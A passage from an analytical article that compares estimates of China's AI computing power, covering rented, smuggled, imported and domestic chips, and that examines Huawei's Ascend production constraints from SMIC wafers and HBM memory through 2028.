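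Counting chips makes the American lead look much smaller than it is in computing power. Zakaria's figures imply about 4.8 million chips inside China, including smuggled ones, averaging less than 0.4 H100e each. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, projected 4.6 million Chinese accelerators for 2025, against 14.3 million American ones. The two counts of Chinese chips agree well, and the second puts the American lead in chips at about threefold.

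Remote access is the largest and least certain item, at 1.03 million H100e (600,000 to 1.8 million). Zakaria assigned a range to each known project, chiefly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, and to data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. He then multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered access. The four large American cloud companies he asked all refused to say how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available for anyone to rent. Chinese firms would have needed about 11% of that pool to reach ChinaTalk's median for remote access.

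Later evidence suggests that the median was too high. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, data centres with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October. The same article puts China's rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100e. Unless rentals elsewhere shrank, Chinese firms were renting only about 0.5 million at the start of 2026, which is below the low end of the April range. That would cut the total for the end of 2025 to about 2.3 million.

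ChinaTalk also changed its view of what rented chips can do. Its November article counts rented clusters as a third of China's frontier-usable compute. In April it had thought that Chinese developers probably could not use rented chips for large training runs, because of the signal delay between China and data centres abroad. But the heavy traffic in training is between chips inside one data centre, and a reader objected that rules on exporting Chinese users' data were probably the bigger obstacle.

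The interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends separately. If the errors in the four estimates were independent, they would partly cancel, and a 90% interval for the total would be narrower. But the revision of the remote-access figure shows that a single item can fall outside its own range.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips amount to 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 193,500 to 1.35 million. The estimate is sensitive to news. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting some $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

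Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smugglers must divert each chip from its legal route and deliver it to someone in China, so Epoch could estimate the total from either diversions or deliveries.

On the export side, Epoch listed the allegations in indictments and press investigations. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that compute. Epoch reduced these numbers because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling, with a central assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

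On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch gave more weight to the export-side estimate, but the combined median is closer to the Chinese-side one. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them pulls the median up.

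The weak point is the detection rate, which Epoch puts anywhere from 10% to 80%. For the same known cases, the low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. Epoch bases its central value on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured one for chips. The combined interval is also narrower than either of the two intervals behind it. Averaging narrows the interval only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent, and several cases appear in both.

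Epoch's median estimate is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, partly because it includes more chips (466,000 against 378,000) and partly because it assumes they were more powerful on average. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank. It counted each chip as a full H100, although the original estimate included many weaker A100s.

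Trade records provide a partial check, covering one route. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China, a pattern that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Smuggling could produce this mismatch because selling these chips is legal inside China and importers there have little reason to hide them. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median. The gap probably overlaps with the known cases, and customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. The gap makes a total below 200,000 hard to believe but does little to limit how high the total could be.

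Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that The Information, an American technology publication, alleged in November 2026 that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. Reuters could not verify the claim. Epoch had counted about 50,000 missing chips for Megaspeed, equal to 111,000 H100e in computing power, and allowed for the possibility that none of them had reached China. Epoch assumed the chips were mostly Blackwells, while The Information listed H100s, H200s and some A100s. If the claim is true and the chips arrived before 2026, the alleged total rises from 282,000 to about 410,000 H100e, before any allowance for undetected smuggling.

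ChinaTalk and Epoch give similar estimates for chips physically in China. ChinaTalk's three domestic items add up to 1.8 million H100e. Epoch describes its 660,000 H100e as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 1.9 million, excluding rentals. ChinaTalk counts fewer smuggled chips but includes about 200,000 H100e from Chinese makers other than Huawei, which Epoch's ownership data omit.

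### Working back from what China does with its chips

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, estimated how much computing power China's AI services and developers need. He too arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and he and Zakaria compared their numbers only after both had finished. His calculation fits on one line:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 237,000 is the number of H100e needed, running nonstop, for all of China's inference. The largest item, at 50,000, is businesses that call AI models from their own software. Corvino began with OpenAI, which has disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Those minimums total 290 trillion tokens, which would take about 41,000 H100e running around the clock at 800,000 tokens per hour each. He added rougher guesses for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others,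 and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. The 50,000 implies an American total of 125,000, and only a third of that total rests on disclosed figures.

Corvino allots another 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial systems, the figure he is least confident in, and 30,000 to the recommendation systems of apps such as Douyin and Taobao. He allots only 1,000 to the 300 million people who use AI casually, at about 1,000 tokens a day each. Yet at the rate used in the business estimate, 800,000 tokens an hour per H100e, these users would need nearly 16,000. They may well use much smaller models, but in that case his estimate assumes that a chip can serve about 16 times as many tokens for casual users as for businesses.

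In July 2026 a spokesperson for China's National Bureau of Statistics put the country's daily token use at several hundred trillion, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. If each H100e processes 800,000 tokens an hour, even 200 trillion a day would take more than 10 million H100e running continuously, far more than anyone thinks China has. At the rate implied for casual users, about 670,000 would be enough. The official number may include many tokens that take little computing power to process, such as text that a system has already read and stored. Either way, token counts are not yet enough to work out how many chips China needs.

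The next step adjusts for utilisation, which here means the share of time a chip is busy, not the share of its peak speed it reaches. Corvino assumes that chips deployed for inference are busy 55% of the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000 H100e.

To estimate training compute, he started from the 2.788 million H800 hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He raised that figure by half, because he thinks Chinese laboratories understate their compute, and used the result to estimate the needs of five major developers, ten mid-sized ones, five state or military-linked bodies and several specialised kinds of model. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so the work requires about 128,000 H100e. Adding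 the inference chips gives an installed base of roughly 558,000 H100e.

In the last step, Corvino multiplies the previous result by five because he assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment. The others are in transit, waiting for installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. He considers 10–30% plausible, which gives a total of 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

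| Share of the fleet at work | Implied fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.58 million |
| 15% | 3.72 million |
| 19% | 2.94 million |
| 20% | 2.79 million |
| 21% | 2.66 million |
| 25% | 2.23 million |
| 30% | 1.86 million |

Corvino writes that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000, which is the average over the whole range (3.72 million divided by 20 points). Because the estimate divides by the percentage, the effect is much larger at the low end. One point changes the total by about 500,000 between 10% and 11%, by 133,000 to 147,000 on either side of 20%, and by 64,000 just below 30%.

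The 20% figure has a more basic problem. If it means the share of chips in use at a given moment, Corvino counts some idle time twice by dividing 558,000 by 0.20, because the 558,000 already allows for idle time. The 20% should apply only to the chips that are running, which are the 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing that total of 271,000 by 0.20 gives 1.4 million, half the published result.

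The 20% could instead mean the share of purchased chips that are in working clusters, whether busy or not. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of the compute sold worldwide was running at the end of 2025. If the same share were running in China, Corvino's workloads would imply only 700,000 H100e there, no more than Huawei's chips alone provide.

China's AI chips may well be used less heavily than the world average. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the allocation of AI chips among Chinese companies as inefficient. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports in December 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. Neither source gives a utilisation rate. It is at least as likely that Corvino's list of workloads is too short, which he considers a risk.

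The match between the two ChinaTalk estimates is therefore weak evidence for either. Any assumed utilisation between about 12% and 31% would have put the workload estimate inside the supply count's interval, and Corvino's plausible range covers most of that span. He acknowledges that both estimates may contain errors that happen to cancel out. If the supply count is right, the comparison mainly shows that China has about five times as many chips as the workloads Corvino identified would need at full utilisation.

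### The Chinese government's figures

Chinese officials report the country's "intelligent computing power" in EFLOPS. According to Pogled.info, a Bulgarian news site, it reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. That equals 2.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit calculations, or 1.3 million if it is for 8-bit ones. The report doesn't give the number format or the types of chip.

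The 16-bit reading is more likely. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels an earlier official figure, 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, as 16-bit. Estimates of chip supply also support this reading. A government speech, pointed out by a reader of ChinaTalk's supply count, gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. At 16 bits, that equals 1.6 million H100s, somewhat more than the 1.4 million H100e that ChinaTalk finds in legal imports and Chinese-made chips. At 8 bits, it would equal 0.8 million, and the government's figure would leave out about 40% of the hardware that foreign researchers can find in company reports.

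However, the series doesn't seem to be a simple count of chips. Growth of 146% in the year to September 2026 implies a total of about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. The total would then have risen by nearly 540 EFLOPS in the last three months of 2025, but by only 1,000 in the next nine. At 16-bit precision, 540 EFLOPS equals almost 550,000 H100s. Huawei shipped the equivalent of about 132,000 H100s in that quarter, and official Nvidia sales had stopped. Smuggling and smaller makers could explain some of the difference, but most of it seems more likely to come from a change in what officials counted or a batch of late reports.

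Pogled.info also reports 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. That is at least 520,000 chips, which would provide only a fifth of the national total even if all were H100s. The rest of the computing power is either in centres with far more than 10,000 chips or spread over many smaller ones, which contribute little to the compute usable for frontier AI.

Some comparisons based on the official series are meaningless. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an April 2026 figure from China's industry ministry with the country's total in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 ranks machines by their performance on a 64-bit arithmetic test and includes only those whose owners take part. The Star notes that the two measures are not directly comparable, and that the United States publishes no national figure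 for AI computing power to compare with China's.

The market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025, and 10,524.3 by 2030, Global Times reported in September 2026. The 2026 forecast is easy to confuse with the government's September figure because the two are within 1% of each other. However, the forecast implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, well below the government's 1,590. IDC has also raised its forecasts over time. According to Tao, it earlier expected China to reach 2,782 EFLOPS only in 2028.

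### Why the totals differ

IFP published the most recent forecast of the whole supply in October 2026. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, IFP expects the compute available to China to grow from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from chips designed in the United States. Remote access would rise from about 1 million H100e to 2.8 million, although the forecast predates the November 2026 US rule restricting such rentals. For 2026, IFP attributes 24% of the supply to remote access and about 22% to smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

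The shares in ChinaTalk's November article imply a national total of about 6 million H100e, though the article gives no total in that unit. This assumes that roughly 1.2 million rented H100e are a fifth of the supply.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total (H100e) | Share by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply, April 2026 | Chips from all sources, mostly to the end of 2025 | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | Legal imports 16%, smuggled 16%, Chinese-made 32%, remote 36% |
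| ChinaTalk, workloads, April 2026 | Chips implied by China's AI work | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million) | None given |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips in China at the end of 2025 | About 1.9 million | Smuggled about a third; remote excluded |
| Chinese government, end of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million at 16 bits, 0.8 million at 8 bits | None given |
| Chinese government, September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.6 million at 16 bits, 1.3 million at 8 bits | None given |
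| IDC and Inspur, forecast for 2026 | 2,576.5 EFLOPS | 2.6 million at 16 bits, 1.3 million at 8 bits | None given |
| IFP, October 2026, for 2026 | Chips from all sources | 4.6 million | Smuggled 22%, remote 24%, other 54% |
| IFP, October 2026, for 2027 | Chips from all sources | 8.8 million | Remote 32%; 65% on US-designed chips |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Chips from all sources | About 6 million (implied) | Remote about 20% |

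All of these estimates measure China's total computing power at a given date. Much of the gap between them comes from their different dates, since the official series more than doubled in a year and IFP expects nearly the same growth again by 2027.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in what the estimates count. IFP's total for 2026 is 2 million higher than the government's September figure at 16 bits. Without the 24% that Chinese firms rent abroad and the 22% that smugglers supplied, IFP's total falls to 2.5 million, close to the official 2.6 million. The government may therefore be counting mainly legal imports and Chinese-made chips, in 16-bit arithmetic. This also roughly fits the end of 2025, when the official figure exceeded ChinaTalk's count of those two sources by less than a fifth. But officials may count some smuggled chips and miss others, so the close match in 2026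 could be a coincidence.

Differences in method matter most for the gap between IFP's 4.6 million H100e and ChinaTalk's implied 6 million. If both ChinaTalk totals are right, the chips inside China grew from 1.8 million H100e to about 4.8 million in less than a year. It is hard to see where the extra 3 million came from. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which is under a million H100e at the recent pace of Nvidia's sales. The Chinese government has in effect blocked imports of the H200, according to the Hindustan Times, and IFP's shares put all smuggled chips at about a million. ChinaTalk probably changed its method as well as its date, so IFP's lower total is safer to use for 2026.

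Corvino's scenarios for the end of 2026 were even higher. He calculated that the fleet would need about 5 million H100e if inference doubled over the year, 11 million if it grew fivefold, in line with global token use, and 22 million if it grew tenfold. IFP's estimate is just below the lowest of these. Chinese operators have evidently found ways to serve more tokens without a matching increase in chips, whether by using more efficient models or hardware that had been idle.

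Market shares can also cause confusion because they cover only one year's sales inside China. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, forecasts that Chinese designs will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. IFP expects US-designed chips to provide 65% of the compute available to China in 2027. These forecasts are compatible because market share leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms already own or rent abroad, and official sales figures don't include smuggled chips.

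These differences in scope could affect how a law applies. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed in December 2025 to cap China's total AI compute at 10% of American capacity. The United States then had about 72% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, so the cap would have been around 1.4 million H100e. China had about a million H100e according to sales records, which is below the cap, but every estimate that included smuggled chips was above it.

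## How many AI chips China can make

Chinese-made chips provided about a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025, and most of them came from Huawei. Huawei designs the Ascend processors but depends on other companies to make their parts. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces the processor silicon. Huawei has used up most of its stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and increasingly needs CXMT, China's largest memory chipmaker.

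Factories make chips on round silicon wafers, which they cut into rectangular pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Memory makers stack memory dies into HBM in a separate process, and a packaging plant then joins processor dies and HBM stacks into a finished accelerator. An Ascend 910C has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, so the scarcer part sets the output:

finished 910Cs = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8) × share that survives packaging

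### Wafers and yield

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside estimates vary widely. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50% for its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites 5–20% for Ascend chips. Die size probably explains part of the difference between the two SMIC estimates. One defect can ruin a whole die, so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. In Epoch AI's example, a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone processor implies a 12% yield for an 800 mm² die at the same defect density.

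The table applies that defect density to Huawei's last two AI chips, using Epoch's estimates of their die sizes and the usual formula for how many dies fit on a 300 mm wafer.

| Chip | Area of each die | Dies per wafer | Yield | Finished chips per wafer | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 7 | 6 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 25 | 13 |

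The Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C, at about 0.5 H100 equivalents compared with 0.8. The Council on Foreign Relations took this as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve its yield. Both explanations could be right, because by these figures Huawei gets twice as much computing power from a wafer of 950s as from a wafer of 910Cs.

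*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year would take 5,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield. At a 5% yield, the bottom of IFP's range, it would take 35,000 wafers a month, more than half of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on these production lines.

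There is little direct evidence that SMIC can make Huawei's Ascend chips in large numbers. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months on similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, wafers that SMIC starts after April don't become finished chips until the following year.

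### Memory as the bottleneck

Huawei's AI chip production in 2024 and 2025 relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Patel and colleagues, China acquired 13 million HBM stacks before and shortly after the United States restricted their sale in December 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between when the controls were announced and when they were enforced. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the start of 2026 Huawei had enough left for another 280,000 chips, and expects the supply to run out during the year.

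After that, output depends mainly on how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) CXMT can make. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million in 2026, while the researcher Erich Grunewald estimated 7 million. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 or 875,000 910Cs. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, as Epoch assumes, 200,000 or 700,000 remain. Patel and colleagues calculated that there would be enough processor dies for more than 5 million chips, so more dies would not raise output under either memory estimate. Another million HBM stacks would add 100,000 finished chips.

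Huawei has partly avoided this limit by designing a chip that can use slower memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, five or six times as many as Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support. The last column of the table shows Epoch's unit estimates multiplied by 0.5 H100e for each 950 and 0.8 for each 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
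|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 950PR moves 1.6 TB a second between memory and processor, half as much as the 910C. The lower bandwidth slows text generation but matters less in prefill, when a model reads the prompt. Half of Huawei's 2026 output will have slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models.

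Epoch's figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's H200, to several Chinese chip designers and was making trial batches. XMC, a smaller company that Epoch also counts as a supplier, had not confirmed any production. If Huawei got no Chinese HBM at all in 2026, Epoch's total would fall from 880,000 to 760,000 H100e.

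### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Forecasts for 2026 differ about eightfold in the number of chips, but in all of them Huawei's computing power is a few per cent of the American total. The H100e figures in the table use the same conversion rates as before.

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei's AI chips | H100e | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | None given |
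| IFP, October 2025 | 310,000–800,000 | 250,000–640,000 | 1–2% of US production |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025, median case | 1 million | 650,000 | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
| Council on Foreign Relations, generous case | 2 million | 1.3 million | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Under 4% of Nvidia's |

IFP's range is 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, compared with 6.89 million for US companies. The low end comes from SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' work, and the high end from Bloomberg. IFP counts five 910Cs as one B300, so its percentages for Huawei are somewhat lower than they would be under the 8-bit measure, which puts the ratio at about three to one.

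Bloomberg also reported, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line in 2026. Some reports based on Bloomberg's give the 1.6 million as chips. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, the top of IFP's range. Epoch's later estimate of 1.5 million counts finished chips, so it is almost twice as high.

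The Council on Foreign Relations considered a scenario in which Huawei does much better than expected, making 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's still falls from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because the analysis assumes that Nvidia makes 50% more chips each year and that each new generation is much more powerful than the last. If Huawei makes half as many chips, its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

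Patel and colleagues had already estimated 2025 production at 805,000 chips when the Council described 800,000 as twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Its estimate for 2026 is halfway between the Council's two cases. By these estimates, Huawei has made more chips than in the Council's central case but has not gained much on Nvidia.

These forecasts are not fully independent. IFP estimates that Chinese HBM could support 275,000 910Cs in 2026, the midpoint of Patel and colleagues' range, and Epoch bases its HBM model on SemiAnalysis's estimates of wafer production. An error in SemiAnalysis's work would therefore affect all three. Only a large error would change the conclusion, since doubling Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output would still leave it below 8% of Nvidia's.

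### Why a large share of units can be a small share of computing power

Huawei estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. TrendForce similarly forecasts a market share near 90% for Chinese designs in 2026. Both claims could be true even if Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

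Market share can rise because a competitor leaves. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, and their share of the Chinese market to double from 45% to 90%. Suppose Chinese customers bought 100 chips in 2025, 45 of them Chinese. With 83% growth, they would buy 82 Chinese chips in 2026. If those were 90% of the market, foreign sales would fall from 55 chips to 9, and total sales from 100 to 91. Chinese buyers would be getting fewer new chips, and those chips would be weaker than the best American ones.

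The same article cites figures from the Chinese news site Guancha showing that 4 million AI chips were sold in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia, 160,000 from its American competitor AMD and 812,000 from Huawei. The Nvidia figure looks high, since ChinaTalk found that China had bought only about 1.5 million H20s in total. It may include smuggled or less powerful chips. Excluding Nvidia and AMD, the other 1.64 million chips were Chinese-made or from small suppliers. Growth of 83% would bring that number to 3 million in 2026.

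If all 3 million chips matched the average Ascend in Epoch AI's estimate, at 0.59 H100e each, they would provide 1.8 million H100e. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, so nearly the entire Chinese market would equal about 8% of Nvidia's shipments. The true share is probably lower, because many chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors, such as Alibaba, are weaker than Ascends.

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips total 23 million H100e, an average of 3.9 each, because it mostly sells the B300 and its successor, Rubin. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power.

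### The case for faster growth

SMIC's expansion is the strongest evidence that China could make many more chips. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to raise its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is adding two factories of its own. At the yield in the earlier example, 100,000 wafers a month would make 30 million Ascend 950s a year. However, the plan implies that SMIC now makes only 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025, so either at least one of these figures is wrong or they cover different production lines.

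The outlook for memory is more mixed. CXMT has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned sites could take the total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware. The consultancy report Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind in HBM, with the next generation, HBM4, on CXMT's roadmap for 2027. But Tom's Hardware reports yields of only 20–30% for CXMT's HBM3E, compared with about 70% at the South Korean leader, SK hynix, and CXMT's chips performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly, because it gives up some of its profit on ordinary memory with every wafer it moves to low-yield HBM. Its gross margin was 85% in the first half of 2026, mostly on ordinary memory.

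Huawei has designed its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a design that bonds whole wafers together, which requires very precise alignment and could reduce yields. According to the same article, Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will have 288 GB of this memory running at 9.6 TB a second, faster than the 8 TB a second of Nvidia's B300. Huawei has not said who manufactures its HBM.

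Huawei also now plans to release the 960 sooner. In September 2025 it scheduled the chip for late 2027, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap*. A year later it moved the first version, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, with the 960PR to follow in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents the change as part of a wider acceleration that includes CXMT's new generation of ordinary memory.

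Launching the 960 earlier would give Huawei a better chip but may not give China more computing power. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, which would make the 960 roughly equal to an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 GB of memory, so a 960 would use three times as much memory for twice the arithmetic. As long as HBM is the scarcest part, switching to the 960 would reduce the H100e that Huawei can make from a given supply of HBM. The 960's faster memory would still help with generating text.

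Better software could help China get more from the chips it has. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and for CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent then placed large orders, that the price of the Ascend 950PR rose by about 20%, and that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026. V4 is good evidence that Ascends can run a leading Chinese model, but training one on them is harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for an earlier model, R2, on Ascends even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

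Better software could greatly increase the output of each chip. Epoch cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. A comparable improvement on Ascends would add more serving capacity than several years of growth in production. More Chinese developers using Ascends would also help Huawei find and fix faults in CANN. But neither change would increase the supply of HBM, and Huawei probably already had more orders than chips, judging by a 20% price increase.

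### What would have to happen by 2028

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, while Huawei would make about 1 million if it had only Chinese HBM. Epoch attributes this hundredfold gap to two causes. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM, down from 73 times in 2026 because of CXMT's growth. Nvidia's chips would also provide 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM, up from 2.7 times in 2026 because they are getting faster.

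Closing a meaningful part of the gap might mean reaching a tenth of Nvidia's output, or about 10 million H100e. Huawei could not get there with more memory alone. Epoch already assumes that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028. Ten times that would be a million wafers a month, well above the capacity of all the factories CXMT has or plans. Smuggling could fill the gap in theory, but Huawei would need ten times its domestic supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, which Epoch considers implausible.

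Huawei's output would rise eightfold, to about 8 million H100e, if CXMT assigned twice as many wafers to HBM as Epoch expects and got twice as much usable memory from each, and if Huawei also doubled the computing power per gigabyte. Doubling the computing power per gigabyte requires more processor silicon. With chips like the Ascend 950 and a yield of 35%, 8 million H100e would take about 53,000 SMIC wafers a month. At a yield of 12.5%, the middle of IFP's range, it would take about 150,000, more than SMIC's two-year target. Production takes eight months, so SMIC would have to reach the necessary rate by about May 2027 to sustain that output throughout 2028.

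The gap with Nvidia is a little smaller if all Chinese companies are counted, because Epoch assigns Huawei only 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028 and other Chinese designers could use the rest. Chinese companies could also make more chips, mainly for prefill, by using slower memory. The gap is also smaller when output is measured in memory bandwidth, where Epoch expects Huawei to reach 3.2% of Nvidia's total in 2028.

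Huawei's most ambitious technical plan will not be ready by then. The company wants to stack layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, to make up for the advanced manufacturing equipment it cannot buy. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC and reports a target of 2031 for matching TSMC's 1.4-nanometre generation. Epoch expects the first Ascend chip with stacked circuits in 2030.

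China looks more likely to reach a tenth of Nvidia's 2028 output in 2030 than earlier. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would let Huawei make 12–18 million H100e, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. CXMT's HBM3E expansion in 2027 will be the early test, because yields that stay near 20–30% would put even Epoch's central forecast for 2028 in doubt.

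## Models of large chip sales to China, and what was delivered

China cannot soon make AI chips on anything like the American scale, so imports are its quickest way to add computing power. In late 2025, while the US government was deciding which Nvidia chips to allow, IFP modelled how far large sales would reduce the American lead. Its smallest export scenario for the H200 amounts to about two million chips in 2026. The US government approved the H200, but the Chinese government held most of the chips back, and perhaps 100,000 had reached Chinese buyers by late October.

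### The rules on direct sales

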